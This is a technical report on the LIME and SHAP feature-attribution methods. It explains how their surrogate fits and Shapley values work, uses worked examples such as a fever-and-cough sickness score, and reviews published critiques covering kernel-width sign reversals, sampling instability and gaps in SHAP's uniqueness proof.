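# LIME and SHAP: How They Explain Predictions and Where Their Meaning Falls Short

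## Feature attribution and local surrogate models

LIME and SHAP are two methods for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. Both split the input into parts, such as the symptoms in a patient's record or the words of an e-mail, and give each part a number meant to show how much it counted towards the prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME ("Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations") in *Why Should I Trust You?*, and Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP ("SHapley Additive exPlanations") in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP takes its rule for dividing up a prediction from game theory. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024), a paper on their use in business research, calls them the most widely used post hoc explainers, meaning methods applied to a model after it is trained.

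### Models, scores and decision boundaries

A machine-learning model is a function that takes in numbers, called features, and returns a number, called a score. Each feature is the value of one variable, such as a patient's temperature, a loan applicant's income or the brightness of one pixel. Training adjusts the constants inside the function, of which there may be billions, until the scores fit a large collection of past cases.

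When a model predicts a quantity, such as the price of a house, the score is the prediction. A classifier, which sorts inputs into classes, usually computes a score for each class, often a probability, and a fixed rule turns the scores into an answer. With two classes, the rule may be a threshold, so that the answer is "flu" if the score for flu is at least 0.5 and "no flu" otherwise. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the answer changes. With two features, every input is a point on a plane, and the boundary is a line or curve across it. The score carries more information than the answer, because patients with scores of 0.51 and 0.99 are both classified as "flu".

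A model that scores inputs with a weighted sum of five features needs no separate explanation, because a reader can look at the five weights. A neural network with millions of parameters can't be read this way, and outsiders often can't inspect the parameters anyway. LIME therefore treats the model as a black box, studying it only through its inputs and outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted a method that would work on any classifier, including kinds not yet invented. SHAP also has a black-box version, Kernel SHAP, alongside faster versions that exploit the structure of particular model types. A black-box method gets all its information about the model from the inputs someone chose to try, so that choice shapes the explanation.

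The parts of the input that an explanation scores need not be the model's features. A text classifier may work on word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent words but that people can't read. LIME instead switches whole words on and off. In an image, it switches superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, while the model receives three colour values for every pixel. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish between the two, and this report does the same. A feature is a variable the model receives, and an interpretable component is a part of the input that the explanation switches on or off. In a table of patient data, the two may be identical.

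### The additive form

The number that a method gives to a feature or component, for one prediction, is its attribution. LIME and SHAP both obtain attributions from a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the complex one. The imitation is local: it concerns one input and altered copies of it, and the surrogate may be badly wrong elsewhere. Lundberg and Lee reason that a simple model is its own best explanation, and that a complex one needs a simpler stand-in. The stand-in has this form:

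g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₙzₙ

Here n is the number of components. Each zᵢ is 1 if component i is present with its actual value and 0 if it is absent. The constant φ₀ is the surrogate's output when every component is absent, and φᵢ is the attribution of component i, the amount its presence adds to the output. For the input being explained, every zᵢ is 1, so the surrogate's output is φ₀ plus all the attributions.

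Suppose a surrogate for a spam filter explains an e-mail containing the words "free" and "meeting", with φ₀ = 0.1, a value of 0.5 for "free" and a value of −0.2 for "meeting". The surrogate gives the whole e-mail 0.4, and the e-mail without "meeting" 0.6. "Free" adds 0.5 whether or not "meeting" is there. The filter itself may well behave differently, for instance by ignoring "free" in any message about a meeting. The additive form cannot represent this dependence, so the method has to include its effect in the separate numbers in some way.

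The black-box model can't process a row of ones and zeros marking which features are present or absent, so the row must be converted back into an e-mail, an image or a patient record. This requires choosing what replaces the absent features. LIME can delete words from text or grey out patches of an image. SHAP is defined using an average of the model's output over values that the absent features might have taken.

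Lundberg and Lee showed that six earlier explanation methods, including LIME, already used the additive form. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) described eight methods in the same way, as fitting a simple function to the black-box model in some neighbourhood of the input. LIME and Kernel SHAP both fit a linear surrogate to altered copies of the input by minimising the squared difference between the surrogate's output and the model's. In this account, they differ in the kernel, the rule that sets how much each altered copy counts in the fit. Han and colleagues note that, strictly speaking, LIME's function of on/off switches cannot approximate a function of continuous features, because the two take different inputs. The surrogate imitates the model only on the copies that the switches can produce.

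### The sickness score

Lundberg and Lee used a model small enough to write out in full. It gives a patient a sickness score from two features, fever and cough.

| Fever (z₁) | Cough (z₂) | Sickness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |

A patient has both symptoms and gets a score of 2. How much of that did the fever contribute, and how much the cough?

### Fitting a score and tracing a boundary

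LIME and SHAP can both explain the sickness score, even though it sorts nobody into classes and so has no decision boundary. Yet LIME is often described as explaining a boundary. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, write that LIME trains its surrogate on the model's outputs and uses it "to explain the local decision boundary". But their own variant of LIME minimises the squared difference between two outputs, weighted by closeness to the input, which involves no boundary. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, also describe LIME as a linear approximation of the boundary, and mention in the same passage that it works with predicted probabilities. A drawing in Ribeiro and colleagues' paper may have encouraged this description, since it shows a coloured region for each of two classes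 and a dashed straight line for the surrogate.

Both methods fit the model's score. According to the LIME software's documentation, users with a classifier should supply a function that returns probabilities. The software then fits a separate linear model for each class the user wants explained. The original paper also allows a cruder output, 1 if the input belongs to the class and 0 if not. In that case the surrogate depends only on which side of the boundary each altered copy falls, but it is still a regression on zeros and ones. If every copy falls on the same side, the output never changes, so the regression has no change to attribute to the components, even if the underlying probability dropped from 0.95 to 0.55.

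The features that change a model's score near an applicant can differ from those that would reverse its decision. In an invented example, a loan model approves anyone with a score of at least 0.5, and one applicant scores 0.9. Lowering this applicant's income reduces the score, but never below 0.7. Debt has no effect until it exceeds €20,000, at which point the score falls to 0.2. A surrogate fitted to copies of the applicant with varied incomes and debts under €20,000 attributes changes in the score entirely to income. This is correct for those copies, but only a debt above €20,000 would reverse the decision. If some copies have debts above that level, debt also gets a large attribution, so the result depends on how much the copies differ from the applicant.

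For a linear classifier, feature attributions roughly match the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary. The weights give this direction, which is the same everywhere and is also the direction in which the score rises fastest. The match is only rough because attributions are not always the weights themselves. For a linear model with independent features, SHAP multiplies each feature's weight by the feature's actual value minus its average.

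For neural networks, how closely an attribution matches the direction of the nearest decision boundary depends on the network. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) studies this for the gradient, the list of slopes of the score at a single input, rather than for LIME or SHAP. The networks it analyses divide the input space into many regions and compute a different linear function in each. When the nearest part of the boundary lies in a different region from the input, the gradient can point towards a line that is not a boundary of the model, only the continuation of some other piece. The paper also proves that if the gradient changes slowly around an input, it differs from the direction of the nearest boundary by at most that rate of change times the distance to the boundary. The gradient is therefore a good guide to the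 boundary's direction when the boundary is smooth and close to the input. In measurements on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the gap between the two directions was 8.48 for an ordinary network and 0.41 for one trained to resist small changes to the image. Something similar should hold for a surrogate fitted to copies very near the input, but switching off a whole word or image patch is a large step, for which the theorem offers little assurance.

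Laugel and colleagues tested LIME on a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. They trained it on artificial data with two features and two classes shaped like interlocking half-moons. For three inputs in different places, they drew the line along which LIME's surrogate outputs 0.5. The lines had similar slopes that followed the overall shape of the data, although the boundary near each input ran in a different direction. One line sloped upwards where the nearby boundary sloped down. Giving distant copies less weight helped somewhat. The researchers proposed finding the nearest input of the other class and sampling around that point, so that both classes are represented. On a credit data set, they measured how well the surrogates agreed with the black-box model's classes close to the input. Agreement averaged 0.67 for LIME with its standard settings, 0.70 with a narrower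 kernel and 0.85 for the new method.

This is good evidence that nobody should read the surrogate's 0.5 line as the model's boundary. It is less clear what the test shows about LIME as a whole, since LIME's fitting procedure is not designed to find that boundary. A person who wants to know what would turn a refusal into an approval needs a method that searches for the boundary, but a surrogate fitted to the model's score is at least the right kind of tool for finding out what the score responded to.

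### Use, and three questions about quality

Feature attribution remains common in practice. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post hoc explanations in a recent project. Feature attribution was the most used class of method, with 24 users (70.6%). When asked why they had picked their method, 18 respondents (52.9%) named ease of implementation or good documentation, 16 (47.1%) its popularity, and 10 (29.4%) the rigorous research behind it (they could give several reasons). The sample is very small, about seven in ten respondents worked in academia, and people who like explanations may have been more likely to respond. The 24 users of feature attribution also used 16 different techniques, so the figure is not a count of LIME and SHAP users. Still, the survey suggests that feature attribution is more prominent in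 practice than in research. Of 617 recent conference papers on explainability that the same team classified using a language model, only 18% were mainly about feature attribution.

About three quarters of the respondents said that explanations had helped them significantly or moderately, but 44.1% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. This is partly because "quality" covers several questions, and answering one well does not answer the others.

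A standard measure of the surrogate's accuracy is R², which Bouyahia and Kalogeratos use and which the LIME software computes with each explanation. It compares the surrogate's errors on the altered copies with the errors of always guessing the model's average score. A value of 1 means the surrogate imitates the model perfectly, 0 means it does no better than the constant guess, and a negative value means it does worse. The value applies only to the copies used to compute it. Han and colleagues proved that when the simple model cannot reproduce the black-box model everywhere, a surrogate that fits well in one neighbourhood always fits badly in some other.

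If R² is 1, the attributions reproduce the model's scores on every altered copy, but a reader still needs to know what replaced the absent parts and what the attributions imply about the effect of changing the input. According to *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, people commonly read LIME's numbers as approximate marginal effects, meaning the change in the score when a feature rises a little. For an on/off component, the number compares presence with absence, which may be a very different change.

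The part of the input that receives an attribution may not correspond to a human concept, meaning a property that people can name and recognise across many inputs, such as "snow" or "striped". A word or a table column often comes close. But an image patch may contain half a wheel and some of the road, and even a perfectly accurate attribution for that patch does not show whether the wheel mattered. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that methods presented as explaining models through concepts leave the term "concept" underspecified, so research on concepts does not supply a ready test for whether a part corresponds to one.

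## How LIME fits a linear model to altered copies of an input

LIME usually fits its surrogate to several thousand altered copies of the input. The procedure that Ribeiro and colleagues published has six steps:

1. Divide the input into d interpretable components, such as the distinct words of an e-mail. A row of d ones stands for the intact input.
2. Draw N random rows of ones and zeros. A zero switches the component off.
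3. Turn each row back into an input that the model can process, and record the model's score for it.
4. Give each copy the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is the kernel width.
5. Select K components with Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero.
6. Fit a weighted sum of those K components by least squares. Its coefficients are the attributions.

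The weight is 1 for an intact copy and falls towards 0 as the copy loses components. Only nearly intact copies count when σ is small, but all copies count almost equally when it is very large.

Lasso adds a penalty on the total absolute size of the coefficients. A high penalty sets them all to zero, and as it is lowered, components enter the linear model until there are K of them. The penalty also makes the remaining coefficients too small, so LIME keeps only the components Lasso selected and refits their coefficients without the penalty.

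Most of the computing time goes to running the model N times. On a laptop, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds, using 5,000 copies. Explaining one prediction from Inception, an image-recognition network, took about ten minutes.

### The objective

Steps 4 to 6 approximately solve a single minimisation problem. LIME looks for the surrogate g with the smallest value of

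Σ π(z) · [f(x_z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over all the random rows z. The altered copy for row z is x_z, the model's score for that copy is f(x_z), and the surrogate's output is g(z). Squaring the errors gives large ones more influence, so one error of 0.4 adds as much to the sum as four errors of 0.2. The kernel weight π(z) then reduces the contribution of errors on distant copies.

Ω(g) penalizes complexity. In the original paper, it is zero if the surrogate uses at most K components and infinite if it uses more, so it works as a hard limit. Finding the best 10 words out of 100 exactly would mean comparing about 17 trillion combinations, so LIME uses Lasso as a shortcut.

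The formula doesn't specify the distance measure or the kernel width. Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME for choosing these, and the penalty, by rule of thumb.

### Text, images and tables

For text, Ribeiro and colleagues measure D by cosine distance, which depends on the proportion of words that remain.

According to *LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020), the image software fills a missing superpixel with its own average colour instead of grey. The software also replaces the last two steps with ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the coefficients. This shrinks them all a little but rarely sets any to exactly zero.

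Tables need a different approach because a numerical value, such as a patient's temperature, can't be deleted. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, describe how the software handles numerical columns. For each feature, LIME sorts the training data into four bins with equal numbers of cases. To make a copy, it picks a bin at random for every feature and draws a value from it. The feature's component is 1 if the new value comes from the same bin as the original, and 0 otherwise.

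For tabular data, an attribution therefore applies to a condition such as "temperature between 37.2 and 38.1", and a copy can meet this condition with a different temperature from the patient's. Two patients whose values all fall in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from random noise, even if the model gives them different scores. A patient with a value just across the edge of a bin may get a very different explanation.

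The default kernel for tables is also much wider than "local" suggests. It gives each copy a weight of exp(−k/(2ν²)), where k is the number of features that landed in a different bin, ν is the kernel width, √(0.75d), and d is the total number of features. If every feature has changed bins, the weight is exp(−2/3), or about 0.51, so the most heavily altered copy counts about half as much as one that stayed in all the original bins.

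### The sickness score at different kernel widths

The sickness score from the previous section has only four on/off combinations, so we can calculate LIME's answer exactly, without random sampling. We define D² as the number of symptoms switched off and a as exp(−1/σ²), and we leave out the penalty.

| Fever | Cough | Sickness score | D² | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 | a |
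| 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 | a |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | a² |

In this model, the effect of fever depends on whether the patient has a cough. Adding fever lowers the score from 5 to 2 for a patient with a cough, an effect of −3, and raises it from 0 to 5 for a patient without one, an effect of +5. A surrogate with one coefficient for fever has to combine these two effects.

The weights determine how. Cough has the same share of the weight in the rows with fever as in the rows without it, so its own effect cancels out. The coefficient of fever is then the weighted average score with fever minus the weighted average score without it:

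(2 + 5a)/(1 + a) − 5/(1 + a) = (5a − 3)/(1 + a)

This coefficient is an average of −3, with weight 1, and +5, with weight a. Cough gets the same coefficient because the model treats the two symptoms alike.

| Kernel width σ | Share of the weight on −3 | Coefficient of each symptom | Constant φ₀ | Surrogate's score for the patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.00 | −3.00 | 8.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.73 | −0.85 | 4.28 | 2.58 |
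| about 1.40 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 3.13 | 3.13 |
| 2 | 0.56 | +0.50 | 2.53 | 3.53 |
| very large | 0.50 | +1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

For the same patient and model, LIME can correctly calculate a negative, zero or positive attribution for fever, depending on the kernel width. A narrow kernel gives nearly all the weight to copies with the cough, where fever lowers the score. A wide kernel gives copies without the cough almost as much weight, and in those fever raises the score. A user who hasn't decided which of these situations matters has no basis for choosing between the signs.

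The surrogate also fits the model poorly at most of these widths. Its R², computed with the kernel's weights, is about 0.10 at σ = 1 and 0.03 at σ = 2, so a user who checked it would have some warning. At σ = 0.25 the fit is almost perfect, but only because the intact copy and the two copies with one symptom removed carry nearly all the weight. For a patient with no symptoms, this surrogate gives a score of 8, while the model gives 0.

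The attributions don't have to add up to the prediction either. At σ = 1, the constant and the two coefficients sum to 2.58, while the model's score is 2. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), an overview for clinical researchers, gives this as a reason LIME explanations are hard to check for completeness.

In *Explaining black boxes with a SMILE*, Aslansefat, Hashemian and colleagues (2023) reran the sickness example with a third, irrelevant symptom, congestion. LIME gave negative values to fever and cough, and a small negative value to congestion. They count this against LIME because people asked to explain the score gave fever and cough positive values. But the formula gives fever and cough negative values at any width below 1.40, so those signs need not be a malfunction. The value for congestion is harder to defend, because in the exact calculation a component that never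 changes the score gets zero at every width. It must come from something else, perhaps the random sampling.

Sokol and Flach report a similar dependence between parts of a photograph. The Inception network classified the picture as an Eskimo dog with a probability of 83%. Of eleven superpixels, two adjacent ones had the highest LIME coefficients, about 0.4 and 0.3. With only the first of them visible, the probability was still 77%. Uncovering the second as well raised it to 81%, a gain of 0.04 for a superpixel with a coefficient of 0.3. Presumably either superpixel shows enough of the dog for the network to recognise it, which a single coefficient for each can't express.

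### The original test of faithfulness

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds the features a model uses. They trained classifiers to tell positive reviews from negative ones on two sets of 2,000 product reviews, one of books and one of DVDs. Two kinds of classifier were simple enough to read directly: decision trees and sparse logistic regression, which computes a probability from a weighted sum of a few words. The researchers limited both to at most ten features for any one review. They therefore knew which words mattered, and LIME could name ten words for each review.

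On average, LIME recovered over 90% of the words on the list for both classifiers and both sets of reviews. A simpler procedure, which repeatedly removes the most influential word, did much worse on the decision trees because deleting a single word often doesn't change a tree's prediction. LIME avoids this problem by deleting many words at once, and the test is good evidence that this helps.

It is weak evidence about complex models, though. The explanation could list as many features as the model had, so LIME had room for every relevant one. The measure was recall, which doesn't count irrelevant words in the explanation. Logistic regression is also close in form to the linear surrogate. A large neural network may respond to hundreds of words and their combinations, in which case there is no short list to recover.

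Recall also ignores the sign and size of the coefficients. In the sickness example, LIME would score 100% at both σ = 1 and σ = 2 because it selects both symptoms each time, even though the signs at σ = 1 are the opposite of those at σ = 2.

### What theory says about simple models

LIME can also be tested by working out mathematically what it returns for a model whose behaviour is already known. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) did this in *Explaining the Explainer* for a slightly simplified version of LIME for tables. They proved that if the model is linear and LIME uses enough copies, each coefficient settles near a fixed value proportional to the model's slope in that feature, which is zero for features the model ignores.

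However, the factor of proportionality differs between features. One of their examples is the function 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight other features that have no effect. The two slopes are equal in size, but LIME's coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1. When they changed the kernel width from 1 to 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation, while the first remained. They advise against relying much on the size of the coefficients.

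*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* analyzes the default software and shows that the kernel width has no effect on the coefficients when the model is linear. The coefficient therefore vanished at 0.53 only because the earlier analysis used a simplified version of LIME. But the number of bins can also make a coefficient vanish, because the coefficient equals the slope times the difference between the average value in the input's own bin and the average over the other bins.

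Suppose a feature's values are spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the input has the value 1. With four bins, the input's bin runs from 0 to 5 and averages 2.5, while the other three average −0.83. The coefficient is the difference, 3.33, times the slope. With five bins, the input falls in the middle bin and both averages are zero, so the coefficient is zero however steep the slope is. For an input of −1, the coefficient is −3.33 times the slope with four bins and zero with five. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this with a linear model of ten features, where going from four bins to five brought all ten coefficients close to zero.

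The kernel width also matters in the default software when the model isn't linear. In a model trained on data about wines, one coefficient changed sign as the width grew. Reversals like the one in the sickness example can therefore also occur in models that weren't designed to produce them.

They recommend wide kernels and consider the default for tables satisfactory. With a wide kernel, a feature's coefficient is easy to interpret. It is the average score when the feature stays in its bin, minus the average score when it moves to another, with the other features varying freely. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) reaches a comparable conclusion, finding that with a wide kernel a superpixel gets a large positive coefficient if the model's score is much higher when that superpixel is present. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) also reaches a comparable conclusion, but notes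 that such simple readings hold only for wide kernels, and that with few copies the computed coefficients may be far from the theoretical ones.

This advice conflicts with the goal of a local explanation. Laugel and colleagues found that a narrower kernel brought the surrogate somewhat closer to the model's behaviour near the input. A wide kernel gives a more dependable number, but that number describes the model's average behaviour over much of the data's range. It seems better to treat the width as part of the question than as a technical setting with one correct value.

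### Different answers from repeated runs

LIME draws its copies at random, so two runs on the same input can give different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues expected the kernel to make the method fairly robust to this noise. Tan, Tian and Li (2023) found in *GLIME* that the kernel can make this variation worse for images.

They explained a network's predictions for 100 photographs, using ten random seeds for each, and compared the lists of 20 superpixels with the largest coefficients. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of superpixels that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. At a kernel width of 0.25, the software's default for images, the index was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 copies, which means that two lists shared about 11 of their 20 superpixels. If an image has 40 superpixels, two lists chosen at random share 10 on average.

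Tan and colleagues trace the instability to tiny weights. They take D² to be the number of superpixels switched off. At a width of 0.25, a copy with one superpixel missing has a weight of about 10⁻⁷. If the image has 20 superpixels and half are missing, the weight is about 10⁻⁷⁰. The sampler switches each superpixel on or off with equal probability, so only about one copy in 50,000 has at most one missing, and in a typical run hardly any copy has a noticeable weight. The ridge penalty doesn't shrink with the weights, so it pushes all the coefficients towards zero, and their order depends on chance. The surrogate's R² was also close to zero.

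With an unlimited number of copies and no penalty, LIME at this width would return the drop in the score from removing one superpixel from an otherwise intact image. This is the −3 in the first row of the table of kernel widths. Computing this drop for each of 20 superpixels takes only 21 runs of the model and no random sampling.

This diagnosis depends on how LIME measures distance. Tan and colleagues' formula uses Euclidean distance, which the original paper proposed for images, but Aslansefat and colleagues describe the current image version as using cosine distance. With cosine distance and the kernel formula that Sokol and Flach give for the software, an image with half its superpixels missing has a weight of about 0.5 at the same width of 0.25. The weights then don't collapse, although the sampling is still random. Readers need both the kernel width and the distance measure to judge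 how local an explanation is.

For tables, sampling noise should be a smaller problem at the default settings because the kernel is wide. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the coefficients converge as the number of copies grows. However, the number of copies their theorem requires rises steeply for narrow kernels, and for widths below 1 the theorem is of little practical use with more than about ten features.

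Sampling more altered copies reduces only the error that comes from random sampling. If the sign of fever's coefficient changes with the random seed, more copies may settle it. They won't settle a sign that changes with the kernel width, because each sign can be correct for the width that produced it.

### Repairs and their costs

*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) lists 48 modified versions of LIME and sorts them by the step they change: making the components, generating the copies, fitting the surrogate or presenting the result. About two thirds change how the copies are generated.

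GLIME is one of these, and its simplest form moves the kernel into the sampling. It keeps each component with probability 1/(1 + a), which is 0.73 for the sickness score at σ = 1, and then counts every copy equally. With enough copies, the result is the same as LIME's. Tan and colleagues report stable explanations from only 200 to 400 copies at a width of 0.25, but this is hard to interpret because their formula keeps each superpixel with a probability of about 0.9999999 at that width. In most runs all 400 copies would be intact images, so the explanations would trivially agree. The results at larger widths are more convincing because the copies do differ, and GLIME still needed fewer of them than LIME for the same stability.

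Another form of GLIME adds small random changes to the input's values instead of switching components off. This keeps the copies close to the original, but the coefficients now describe the effect of small changes in value, not the effect of a word or patch being present, which LIME was designed to measure.

Other versions of LIME address the randomness directly. DLIME groups the training data into clusters and uses the cases nearest to the input, so repeated runs give identical results. But it needs training data, and Tan and colleagues note that its surrogate may be a poor approximation near the input. S-LIME uses a statistical test to decide how many copies a stable explanation needs, which can substantially increase computing time. BayLIME combines the copies with prior knowledge about the components. This makes the coefficients more stable, but a strong prior will also influence the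 explanation, regardless of how the model behaves.

Aslansefat and colleagues compared several of these methods on an artificial function of five features, running each one 20 times. LIME and S-LIME were somewhat unstable, while BayLIME, SHAP and their own method, SMILE, were stable. SMILE surrounds every altered copy with further random copies and compares whole groups, which multiplies the number of times the model must run.

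None of these repairs removes the dependence on kernel width. OptiLIME searches for a width that balances stability against the surrogate's accuracy, which at least replaces a rule of thumb with a stated criterion. For the sickness score, though, stability can't help choose a width, because the exact calculation is perfectly stable at every width. Accuracy alone would favour the narrowest kernel, because the surrogate then has to approximate the least of the model's behaviour.

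A more flexible surrogate addresses the cause of the reversal. QLIME fits a quadratic function, and LIMEtree fits a regression tree, a series of yes/no questions about the components that ends in a predicted score. A tree with four end points reproduces the sickness score exactly, including that fever raises the score only when there is no cough. But the reader has to interpret a set of conditions instead of one number per component. With 20 superpixels there are over a million combinations, so a tree small enough to read also has to simplify.

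Little is known about how the variants compare with one another. Knab and colleagues found public code for only about half of them. Many papers compare a new variant only with the original LIME. Papers that include another variant often choose S-LIME or BayLIME because code for both is available.

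## How SHAP divides a prediction among features

LIME's user chooses the kernel width, and in the sickness example that choice determines whether fever gets a negative or a positive number. Lundberg and Lee wanted a method without such a choice, so they listed the properties that a set of attributions should have and asked which rule satisfies them all. Game theorists had already answered a very similar question about how to divide money.

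### Orders of joining

A cooperative game has a set of players and a value function, which gives the amount that each coalition of players can earn. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the earnings of the full group. The players join one at a time, and each gets the resulting change in value. That change depends on who has already joined, so a player's Shapley value is the average of these changes over every possible joining order.

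SHAP treats the features as players. The value of a coalition is the model's output when the features in it keep their actual values and the rest are absent. For the patient with a fever and a cough, there are two orders:

| Order | Change when fever joins | Change when cough joins |
|---|---|---|
| Fever, then cough | 0 to 5: +5 | 5 to 2: −3 |
| Cough, then fever | 5 to 2: −3 | 0 to 5: +5 |
| Average | +1 | +1 |

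Each symptom gets +1, and together they account for the patient's score of 2.

Lundberg and Lee also used an example in which three men together earn $1 for each correct answer by the best scorer among them. The first man has 5 correct answers, the second has 4 and the third has none, so they earn $5. The first man joins before the second in half of all possible orders, and then he adds $5. In the other half he raises the earnings from $4 to $5, which adds $1, so his Shapley value is the average, $3. The second man adds $4 if he joins before the first and nothing if he joins after, so his value is $2. The third man never adds anything, so his value is $0.

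With M features there are M! orders, but the change when a feature joins depends only on which features came before it, not on their sequence. Grouping the orders accordingly gives the formula

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all coalitions S that lack feature i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v is the value function. The features in S can be ordered in |S|! ways and those added after i in (M − |S| − 1)! ways, so the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Every coalition size has the same total weight. With three features, the case where i is added first counts for a third of the average, the case where it is added last for another third, and the two cases where it is added second for a sixth each.

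### Linear models and the starting point

SHAP averages the model's output over the values that absent features might take, so the constant φ₀ is the average prediction. The features' attributions add up to the difference between the prediction being explained and that average.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, work this out for a linear model, b + w₁x₁ + … + w_M x_M, with independent features. An absent feature contributes its weight times its average. When it joins, its actual value replaces the average, and the output changes by

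wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ])

where E[xᵢ] is the feature's average. The change is the same whichever features are already present, so there is nothing left to average.

Suppose a model predicts 1 + 2x₁ + 3x₂, the features average 4 and 1, and an input has the values 5 and 3. The prediction is 20 and the average prediction is 12. SHAP gives the first feature 2 × (5 − 4) = 2 and the second 3 × (3 − 1) = 6, which add up to the difference of 8. A feature whose value is average gets zero, however large its weight.

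In 2017 Lundberg and Lee printed φ₀ = b for this case, which can't be right in general. Here it would give 1 + 2 + 6 = 9 instead of 20. The constant should be b plus the sum of each weight times its feature's average. That sum is zero, leaving just b, only in special cases, such as when every feature averages zero.

### The uniqueness theorem

Lundberg and Lee ask for three properties:

- **Local accuracy:** φ₀ and the attributions add up to the model's prediction for the input.
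- **Missingness:** a component that is absent from the input itself gets zero.
- **Consistency:** take two models and one feature. If adding the feature raises the first model's output at least as much as the second's, whichever other features are present, then its attribution for the first model is at least as large.

Missingness concerns inputs that lack a feature value, such as a record with a missing measurement, and has no effect on a complete record. It does not depend on whether the model uses the feature.

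In the sickness example, LIME's values violate local accuracy but satisfy consistency. Each coefficient is an average of two effects, −3 and +5, with positive weights, so raising either effect raises the coefficient.

The theorem is that the Shapley values are the only additive attributions with all three properties. It rests on a result in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, where Young (1982) proved that the Shapley value is the only efficient, symmetric and strongly monotonic rule for dividing the value of a game among its players. Efficiency means that the shares add up to the value of the full group, and symmetry means that they don't depend on how the players are labelled. Strong monotonicity is the game-theory property that consistency is adapted from.

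Part of the proof shows that a feature gets zero if it never changes the value function. It uses a second game in which every coalition is worth nothing. There, symmetry makes all the shares equal and efficiency makes them add up to zero, so each is zero. The feature has no effect in either game, so strong monotonicity requires its share to be the same in both, which means it is zero in the original game too. Congestion, the irrelevant symptom to which LIME gave a small negative value in one test, therefore gets exactly zero in an exact SHAP calculation if it never changes the value function.

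Lundberg and Lee left symmetry off the list of three because they believed that consistency implies it. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor's thesis by van Batenburg (2025), shows that it doesn't. The counterexample is a rule that removes the features in one fixed order and gives each the resulting drop in the score. In the sickness example, removing fever first takes the score from 2 to 5, so fever gets −3. Removing cough next takes it from 5 to 0, so cough gets +5. These numbers add up to 2, and each is a single effect of adding one feature, so the rule also satisfies consistency. Yet the two symptoms get very different numbers even though the model treats them identically. The theorem as stated in 2017 is therefore false, although *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2016) had included symmetry among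 its assumptions.

van Batenburg found two more problems. If some components are absent from the input, a symmetry condition that covers all components can contradict missingness and local accuracy, so it should apply only to the components that are present. The printed formula also uses the total number of components where it should use the number present. In one example with two of three components present, the resulting attributions add up to 1 when they should add up to 2. With these corrections, the thesis proves the theorem in full. None of this changes the Shapley values themselves, but it does show that symmetry is a separate decision.

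Some researchers deliberately give up symmetry. Kumar and colleagues describe a proposal to average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. Under this proposal, a feature that fully determines another gets all the credit the two would otherwise share.

The theorem also takes the value function as given. Two analysts who replace absent features differently are using different value functions, so they get different answers, each unique for its own value function. If they agree on the value of every coalition and both accept the theorem's properties, they must divide the credit the same way.

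### Doubts about additivity

Shapley's own proof used different assumptions: efficiency, symmetry, a zero share for players who never change the value, and additivity. Additivity means that a player's share in the sum of two games is the sum of the player's shares in each. According to Kumar and colleagues, game theorists have called this axiom "mathematically convenient" and less innocuous than the others, since the sum of two games has no especially clear meaning. Basteck and Huettner (2023), in *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value*, also find its normative appeal arguably weaker than that of the other axioms. One reason for doubt is that players who take part in two games at once may be able to make bargains that neither game offers alone.

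The objection is weaker for prediction models, because sums of models are common. A random forest averages the scores of its trees, so it seems reasonable for its attributions to be the average of the trees' attributions.

Kumar and colleagues themselves show that, without additivity, a rule can satisfy the other assumptions by giving zero to features that have no effect and splitting the total equally among the rest. In the linear example above, this rule would give each feature 4 instead of 2 and 6, although the second accounts for three times as much of the change as the first.

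They argue that Shapley values can be just as uninformative for models that aren't sums. Suppose a model multiplies its features, which are independent and average zero. If any feature is absent, the average output is zero. The last feature to join therefore gets credit for the whole prediction, and averaging over the orders splits that credit equally. If three features have the values 10, 1 and 0.1, the product is 1 and each feature gets a third. This is a defensible division of credit, since setting any of the three to its average makes the product zero. But a small increase in the third feature changes the output a hundred times as much as an equal increase in the first, and the attributions don't show this.

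The debate over additivity applies to SHAP even though SHAP's theorem doesn't assume additivity. Young deduced additivity from efficiency, symmetry and consistency, so anyone who rejects it must also reject at least one of those three properties.

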